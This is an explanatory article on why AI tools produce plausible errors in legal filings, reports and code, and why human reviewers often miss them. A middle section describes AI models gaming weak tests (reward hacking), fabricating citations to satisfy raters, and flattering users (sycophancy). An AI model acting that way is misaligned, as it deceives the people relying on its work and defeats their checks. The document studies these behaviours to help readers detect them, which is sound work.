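The legal profession keeps unusually good records of errors in AI-written text, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations and judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a public database. He adds a case when a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material; an opponent's accusation alone isn't enough. In some of the decisions, nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Each entry records whether the filing contained an invented authority, a made-up quotation or a misrepresentation of a real source.

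*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. Quarterly case numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

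Recent counts may rise, because the latest quarter is incomplete and a case enters the database only after someone notices the error, a court rules on it and Charlotin hears of the ruling. But the use of AI in law has been growing, so even a steady count would suggest that each AI-assisted filing is less likely to contain an error. We can't tell from the data whether that would be because the models improved or because lawyers learned to check their output.

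The count also isn't an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by a company that sells software to law firms, divides an earlier total of American cases by the roughly 40 million filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000. Clio points out that this includes only the errors somebody caught. Many of the 40 million cases presumably contain no AI-written text, so the rate among filings that contain it must be higher, perhaps much higher.

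*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how such an error reached the court in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs' lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. In January the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted the next day what had happened and filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

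A text search could expose the fault in the first version of the brief, because the quoted words weren't in the decisions. The corrected version no longer had that fault, so anyone checking it would have to read each decision to see whether it supports the brief's claims. Citing decisions for claims they don't support now seems to be the more common problem. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that said in February that the trouble "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

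Officials make these mistakes too. Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. The State*, a Georgia case from May 2026, lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI, and the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. These are escaped errors because the people whose job was to test the arguments signed off on them.

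A person can pass on AI text without meaning to use a writing tool. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's understanding that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search. A rule that lawyers must check AI drafts might not have caught this, because no one had asked for a draft.

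Giving a tool access to a library of real cases does not eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist legal research tools with such access hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Those products are now old, but a few of Charlotin's April 2026 entries on invented citations still name specialist products, including CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé.

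Tests of longer legal work are stricter. The legal AI company Harvey built a set of tasks in which an agent reads files and produces documents that must meet a list of requirements. Vals AI runs its own version, and in its latest results the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a final score of 27.08%. This doesn't mean that 73% of the documents contain falsehoods, because a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still fail it. Artificial Analysis has its own version with 120 tasks, and it also checks each document against the source files for falsehoods. It gives no credit to work with even one material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. A client would judge the work in a similar way, because a contract summary with one invented clause is worse than no summary.

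### Seven ways a report can be wrong

The library's report to the town council could go wrong in each of the following ways.

| Kind of error | Example in the report | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | March had 412 bookings, when the records show 388 | Compare the figure with the records |
| Invented source | A footnote cites a national survey that nobody carried out | Look for the source |
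| Real source that doesn't support the claim | A real survey of reading rooms appears as evidence about meeting rooms | Open the source, find the relevant passage and read around it |
| Outdated fact | The hire charge is the one from before April's increase | Establish when the statement was true and look for later changes |
| Omission that changes the meaning | Morning use fell by half, with no mention that the library was closed on many mornings | Search the records for what the text leaves out |
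| Unwarranted certainty | "Residents prefer evenings", on the strength of one month's bookings | Compare the wording with the strength of the evidence |
| Accurate but useless | Twelve pages of monthly totals, when the council wants to know whether to build another room | Find out what the reader has to decide |

An invented source is usually the easiest error to catch. CourtListener, a free archive of American court records, lets developers check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million others and flags any it can't find. Hicks, whose organisation runs the archive, says the tool confirms that a case exists and shows where to read it, but the reader still has to check whether the case supports the point.

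Outdated facts are hard to spot because the source is genuine and may say exactly what the text claims. A court decision remains published with its wording unchanged after a higher court overturns it, so lawyers check a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each case. Few other fields have anything like it. Without one, the library's manager would have to know that charges went up in April, or think to ask.

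To catch an omission, a checker needs an independent idea of what a complete account would contain, because there is no suspicious sentence to look up. The States United researchers had this when they compared ChatGPT's lists with the actual candidates. Hicks mentions a subtler form in tests of AI-written briefs, where even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments that had appeared in earlier filings, and a judge reading the brief would see nothing wrong.

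Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations "were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors", as quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). This was a single study of chatbots from the first half of 2026, but a reviewer who skims polished passages and slows down at clumsy ones may be giving the least attention to the text most likely to be wrong. The EBU and BBC's guide to judging news answers lists an over-confident tone as an error in its own right. Looking up a fact won't correct this error, because the problem is wording such as "shows" where the evidence only suggests.

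Accurate text can also do harm. In the tests Hicks describes, the models' drafts sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to concede. Such a concession may be legally correct and cite real sources, and only a lawyer who knows the client's position would remove it. More often the problem is just padding, which wastes readers' time.

### Why nobody can run the tests on a report

Because a program does something when it runs, a test like the one for double bookings can check what it does without anybody reading the code. The same test can run again after every later change with almost no extra effort.

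A computer can't test a sentence in a report by running it, so someone has to work out what the sentence claims and then check whether it is true. "Demand has shifted towards evenings" might mean that evening bookings rose, or that their share of all bookings rose while the total fell, and the records could support one reading and contradict the other. Two careful people may disagree about whether a source supports a claim, though they would seldom disagree about whether a software test passed.

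Factual benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using questions with short, settled answers, which are marked against a key. The marking can still be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a valid answer may fail an exact match because the key omits it. A new report like the council's has no key, because nobody has already written down every correct statement it should contain.

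Software can add up a column, confirm that a link opens or search a source for quoted words, and it makes sense to automate all of these checks. But text can pass an automated check and still be wrong. The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, for example, would have passed a quotation check once its quotation marks were removed.

Checks on text also become outdated sooner. If the manager shortens "evening bookings rose in two of the five rooms" to "evening bookings rose", her earlier check against the records no longer covers the sentence. A statement she verified in October may be false by December even if nobody has edited it.

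People often discover faulty code when they use it, because a page fails to load or a group finds its booked room taken. Nothing visibly fails when a council member reads a wrong figure in a report, and most reports go to readers who have no reason to look for mistakes. In court, the opposing side reads briefs hoping to find mistakes, which is probably why so many of the documented cases come from there.

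## Why do the tools make errors that look right?

AI tools make plausible errors for three main reasons: models guess when they lack a fact, training rewards them for satisfying tests and raters that check only part of the work, and users leave out information the tool needs. Better training can reduce the first problem and much of the second, but it can't supply requirements that users left out.

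### Guessing when the answer is missing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to both stages of training: pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training, when developers turn it into an assistant.

Their argument starts from a link between writing true statements and recognising them. A model that writes only valid statements must give them high probabilities and give errors low ones, so anybody could use its probabilities to sort one from the other. Imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors picked at random. The model's verdict on an item is "valid" if it gives the item a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. With *V* as the number of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

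error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the probability the model gives to the items above the cutoff and the probability the training text gives them. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, and *V*/*E* is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. When both terms are small, a model that sorts badly must write falsehoods.

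If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing the one right date over the 364 wrong ones. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date "invalid". That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the sorting error is 50%. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

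Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen most of the morning's species only once should expect many new ones in the afternoon. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

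*Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It mentions obituaries and town meeting notes as likely sources of facts that appear only once, whereas country capitals appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. The theory explains less well why models have often invented references to books and articles, since authors publicise their work and most references should appear several times. The *Nature* version suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

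Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual way of grading models discourages it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, from which the benchmark in METR's study of maintainers was derived. On SWE-bench, an agent that admits it can't fix a problem gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

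Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule, which the instructions would state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the examiner chooses. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 60% it loses 0.6. With *t* = 0 a wrong answer costs nothing, so a guess never loses, and even a 1-in-365 stab at a birthday beats leaving the question blank.

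The *Nature* version shows how much the grading matters. In February 2026 the researchers put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the safer version lower. When the instructions set terms equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

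A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong under ordinary instructions, and declined the rest. When instructed to guess every time, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so most of the extra errors came from answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

Training can make a language model more or less likely to say "I don't know", as GPT-5-mini's results show. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model can't choose between answering and staying silent, because it must always produce a next word, but "I don't know" is also a string of words it can produce. The objection works better as a warning against assuming that a model can reliably detect when it lacks an answer.

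The proof in the 2025 paper is narrower than the title suggests, because it applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The proof also assumes training text without errors, which makes it optimistic, since models repeat mistakes in real text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the 2024 theory behind this work, a "fact" is whatever the source documents contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true.

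### What training and search have done about guessing

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen-3-4B, for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. Wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model declined to answer 41% of the questions. The same reward led another small model to decline every question. The method also failed on open-ended questions, because the models so rarely said "I don't know" before training that there was little to reward.

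*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how penalising errors can backfire. A small model was trained on school maths problems, earning 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. About 70% of its answers were right at the start, so the break-even penalty was 0.7/0.3, or roughly 2.3 points. With smaller penalties, it kept answering. At four times the break-even penalty, answering scores better than abstaining only above 90% accuracy. The model reached 77% to 80%, then stopped answering during training, although it could have solved most of the problems. *KARL* (2026) describes a related problem. If every attempt at a question is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining always scores higher, so the model learns to refuse questions before it learns which ones it can answer.

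The companies behind the largest models seem to have struck very different balances between guessing and declining to answer. In June 2026, hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' test ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). Gemini 4's rate of about 4% on a later, harder version of the test is strong evidence that developers can train a capable model to guess much less.

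Search helps by supplying facts that training missed, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful and the grader gives no credit for admitting it, guessing is still the model's best option. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore rewards search agents during training for refusing to answer. The reward starts at one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so refusing a question it would get right 80% of the time earns 0.2, and refusing one it would get right 10% of the time earns 0.9. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often.

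### Satisfying the test instead of the requirement

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can score well while doing worse on the real goal, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose an agent has to stop the library's website from accepting overlapping bookings, and the project has two tests. Times are hours on the 24-hour clock.

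```python
def can_book(start, end, booked):
    return all(start != s for s, e in booked)

booked = [(14, 16)]                    # an existing booking
assert not can_book(14, 16, booked)    # same slot: refused
assert can_book(16, 18, booked)        # back to back: accepted
```

Both tests pass. But the function compares only starting times, so it accepts a booking from 15 to 17, when the room is taken until 16. The correct condition is that the new booking ends before each existing one starts, or starts after it ends:

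```python
    return all(end <= s or start >= e for s, e in booked)
```

An automatic grader with these two tests would give both versions full marks. If an agent produces the shorter version often enough in training, the grader reinforces it as strongly as the correct one.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this gap on 30 large programming tasks. The agent can see tests that check features one at a time, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The difference between its scores on the two sets indicates how far the agent has fitted its code to the visible tests. The researchers conclude that pass rates are an unreliable sign of code quality, and they expect the problem to grow as agents take on longer work. A small gap doesn't prove that the code is correct, since the hidden tests are also finite.

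An agent can get an undeserved pass without exploiting the grader. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven of the tests it was asked for but put them in a new file, although the task required an existing one. The grader missed the mistake and passed the work. The researchers attribute this to a weak grader rather than reward hacking, because nothing in the record shows the agent using a loophole. The consequence is the same for the person who receives the code, but the remedy differs. A stricter grader fixes this case, whereas a model that has learned to look for loopholes may find another.

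*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites an audit by Zhong and colleagues, which found that an agent could exploit loopholes in 16% of 1,968 benchmark tasks. It also cites a study by Ren and colleagues, in which the share of correct answers that a model reached by an invalid shortcut, such as trying every option, rose from 2.2% on easy science questions to 37.4% on the hardest. If coding follows the same pattern, shortcuts will be most frequent on difficult tasks, where reviewers also have the most trouble spotting them.

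Raters, rather than tests, judge a model's writing, and a rater who doesn't open the sources can't tell a real citation from an invented one. Naboulsi tested whether this leads models to invent citations, using 900 questions and twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. Naboulsi then built an automatic rater that scored answers only on surface features of their citations. It gave the post-trained answers the higher score 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

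That is what reward hacking would look like, but Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The study's prediction that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest was wrong. The models may simply have been following the instruction to supply citations. Proof would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes.

The newest models seem to have largely lost this habit but become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский from November 2026, describes how Stanford researchers gave twenty models the prompts from studies of 50 known weaknesses. Nearly half the weaknesses had practically disappeared, and the latest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

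User ratings are a likely cause. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model praised almost any idea. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions in training. Cheng et al. (2026) found that models giving personal advice endorse users' actions 49% more often than other people do. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and more eager to use the model again. When a manager asks a writing tool whether her report is convincing, it may say yes because users tend to reward that answer.

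Hidden tests, tests the agent didn't write, and raters who open the citations all make the score a better measure of the goal. Each takes more work than the check it replaces, and none covers everything the user cares about.

### What nobody told the tool

Kalai and colleagues leave one kind of error out of their theory because nobody could detect it from the request and the answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer that may be accurate in every detail but is about mobile phones.

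A stronger model would avoid some errors of this kind. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often chose each word from the two before it. Such a model can't reliably finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of" to choose the next one. It must get at least half of these completions wrong. A modern model uses the whole sentence and chooses the right pronoun. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

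Suppose two libraries send an agent the same request and identical code. One needs fifteen minutes between bookings for cleaning and the other doesn't, but neither mentions it. Any model, however capable, would lack the information it needs, like the old model that was given only "out of". No single default would suit both libraries. The agent could make the gap a setting, but somebody would still have to choose the value.

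Most missing context falls somewhere between these extremes. What matters is whether the information exists in a place the tool can reach.

| What the tool lacked | Where the information is | What would prevent the error |
|---|---|---|
| The project already has an overlap check | In the code | A more thorough search of the project |
| The hire charge rose in April | In the council's published minutes | A search for later changes |
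| Groups may book back to back | Implied by years of past bookings | A good inference, or a question |
| The council wants to decide whether to build another room | In the manager's head | A question |
| Whether visitors may see who booked a room | Nowhere, because nobody has decided | A decision by the library |

Better models will make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds in the table, and giving a tool access to more records makes other mistakes avoidable. Inferring what a client wants from existing code is riskier. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents act as freelancers and question a simulated client before building anything, instructs them to treat the code's behaviour as "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants. For example, the library's old system may have allowed back-to-back bookings on purpose, or because nobody had thought about cleaning.

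*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that earlier studies found ambiguity and missing information to be among the main reasons agents fail. Its own experiments test which missing details affect software tasks most and whether the user can supply them. A manager, for example, can say what a report is for, but she may not know which date format the booking system uses, and in that case asking her only delays the work.

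*AM-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of missing information by giving agents a complete version of a task and versions with some information vague or absent, then judging all the results against the same intended outcome. It also points out that an average score can mislead, because an agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. The difference matters to users because an agent that fills a gap by guessing may guess right one day and wrong the next, given the same instructions.

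Right-or-wrong grading also makes this problem worse. On most benchmarks, asking for clarification earns no points, so a model that fills a gap in the request with a plausible assumption will outscore one that asks. Developers can reward models for asking useful questions, and teams can write down their conventions where the agent will read them. Neither measure helps when the requester recognises a requirement only after seeing a draft.

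### Why the errors don't look like errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so models learn to get them right as they get larger. Arbitrary facts don't follow such patterns, so a model's prose and formatting can be nearly perfect while it still gets facts wrong.

In a person's work, polish and correctness usually go together. Someone who writes a clumsy summary of a contract may not have understood it, and a programmer who names variables carelessly may have been careless about the logic. Experienced editors and developers use such signs to decide where to look harder. The signs aren't proof, but they are quick to check, and they work because the same effort and knowledge go into both polish and correctness.

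A language model writes equally fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral thesis, each gave a different wrong title, and all three sounded like real computer science theses. Guesses also tend to be specific, because graders reward "September 30" and not "sometime in autumn", and readers usually take precision as a sign that somebody looked the fact up. The faulty booking function above is likewise short, tidy and easier to read than the correct one.

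Training can also weaken a less visible cue to errors, the model's own confidence. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Automated raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that language models acting as judges favour longer answers and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Training on such judgements improves the writing but not necessarily its accuracy, so reviewers have fewer rough passages to suggest where the mistakes are.

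## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors in AI output, but in several experiments they missed more than they found. Physicians checking AI-drafted messages overlooked about two thirds of the faulty ones. In observed coding sessions, only 2 of 14 developers noticed a security problem that nobody had mentioned. Much AI-written code also has no recorded human review, although that seems to be changing.

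### How much code people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review, by a person or a machine, for 61.4% of them. AI agents alone reviewed about 23%, and a person took part in the recorded review of the remaining 15.9%.

People wrote 11,118 of the review comments. In 28.4% of those, the person was steering an agent rather than assessing the code, for example by telling it to fix a formatting failure. Another 7.1% dealt with automated checks. Duma and colleagues count the rest as human review, but that includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism, so fewer than two thirds of the comments assessed the code.

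A change may have been reviewed even if there is no record of it. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, and a developer who steered the agent may have inspected every edit before the pull request existed. An approval can also be recorded without a review, since anyone can type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") without opening a file.

Code written by people often gets no recorded review either. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare human-written pull requests with agents', people took a recorded part in 30.8% of the human-written ones and 30.1% of the agents'. The gap was wider among pull requests that had any review, where people alone reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones and 8.1% of the agents'.

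Human review of agents' work has probably become more common since those data were collected in 2025. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged pull requests. The share of agents' merged work that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the usual rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026.

However, they report that in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. She can best judge whether the change does what she meant, but is unlikely to notice a requirement she forgot to mention.

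Companies report much more review than the open-source records show. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In it, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

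CodeRabbit, the vendor that sponsored the survey, benefits if human review looks inadequate. The 26% includes only respondents who chose the most confident answer, so the other 74% weren't necessarily unsure. A more practical finding is that 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. AI-written code gives reviewers few visible clues, as explained in the previous section.

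### What reviewers miss in code

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Two participants reviewed the code's security successfully, in different ways. One saw at once that an AI-written page for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the secure login session. Anybody can alter a form, so one user could edit another's profile. The second participant asked the AI whether the code had further security problems, and it raised a kind of attack that the participant admitted not having thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that contained vulnerabilities. Most of these developers weren't looking for the kind of fault they missed, though 14 people are too few to estimate a detection rate.

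People may miss errors even when they know to look for them. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Copilot helped them write working code, particularly on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it, and many didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure. Since the same developers also wrote insecure code without Copilot, their main problem may have been a lack of security knowledge rather than too much trust in the tool.

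In a 2023 experiment in which 47 people did security-related programming, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure (Perry and colleagues, summarised in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Assistants were much weaker then, so the difference in security may have shrunk, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging their own code.

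In a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was sometimes wrong, the code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

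That result seems to conflict with what reviewers say about themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents may apply this extra caution in their own projects, where they know the code and have to deal with the consequences, but the survey did not observe their actual reviews.

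Review records suggest that reviewers may become less cautious over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during 2025. These reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, and requested changes in 11.2% of the earlier reviews and 5.6% of the later ones. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals, but it uses the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

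Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. However, reviewers' approval rates rose with the number of reviews they had done, and the date made little difference, which favours habit.

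If reviewers were approving faulty AI code, the developers who submitted it should have more to fix afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested this at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled change than after other changes. But they also submitted more new features, so they were busier overall. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. This result is only weak reassurance, because the study couldn't match fixes to the files they repaired, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who could, found that agents' changes needed repair about 1.6 times as often as people's.

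### What reviewers miss in text

Much of the evidence on text comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to draft consultation notes and replies to patients. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in which primary care physicians handled AI-drafted replies, some containing errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which suggests a sample of only about 20 people. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the participants were physicians checking text in their own field.

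Results from ordinary use are harder to interpret because nobody plants the errors. Taylor et al. (2026) studied a pilot of an AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes of a consultation. Of the 356 notes they assessed, 94.7% had no significant error. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, which a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats as a sign that people stop checking accurate tools. That's possible, but a careful reader would also leave many notes alone when about 19 in 20 have no significant error. The differences between physicians are more worrying. On average, one changed 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Taste in wording may explain part of that range, but it's hard to believe that they all checked equally closely.

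In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported checking only 70% of AI-drafted content on average. They checked less if they trusted the tools more, and more if they had seen the tools make errors. Some may have skipped passages they had good reason to consider safe, but the survey couldn't distinguish this from carelessness.

Human review can work very well. The paper *For the record*, a review of research on clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in these notes are easier to catch because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and the doctor was present at the conversation. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, and many reviewers have no memory to check the text against. Correcting even a short note also takes time. The same paper reports that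 clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

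| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Rating a mammogram differs from checking a report or a code change, and the researchers made up the AI product, so these percentages don't apply to writing tools. But the experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can lead specialists to misjudge a case they would otherwise get right.

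Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People accept wrong suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and they overlook problems the tool didn't mention, such as a missing test. An experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) illustrates the second kind. People who started from an AI-written review focused on the places it pointed to and found no more high-severity problems than those who reviewed the code unaided.

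Spinellis also points out that a reviewer can wrongly believe she understands the code, a problem that more effort alone won't solve. A programmer who changes an unfamiliar program by hand quickly finds out if she has misunderstood it, because her change won't work. When an agent writes the change and it passes the tests, nothing exposes her misunderstanding. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers, an effect they call the illusion of explanatory depth. Spinellis suggests that the same happens with algorithms and software designs. This argument draws on general psychology rather than an experiment on code review, but it fits the 44 developers, many of whom thought their insecure code was finished.

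The evidence suggests that having the tool explain itself does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a model's biased answer did no better after reading its step-by-step reasoning. That study's estimates are very imprecise, but the result makes sense, since a fluent explanation of a wrong answer only adds more fluent text.

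### When errors become rare

Better tools may make the remaining errors harder to catch because there are fewer of them. In 2005 Wolfe and co-authors described the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare. Someone who rarely finds anything comes to expect nothing and may stop looking sooner.

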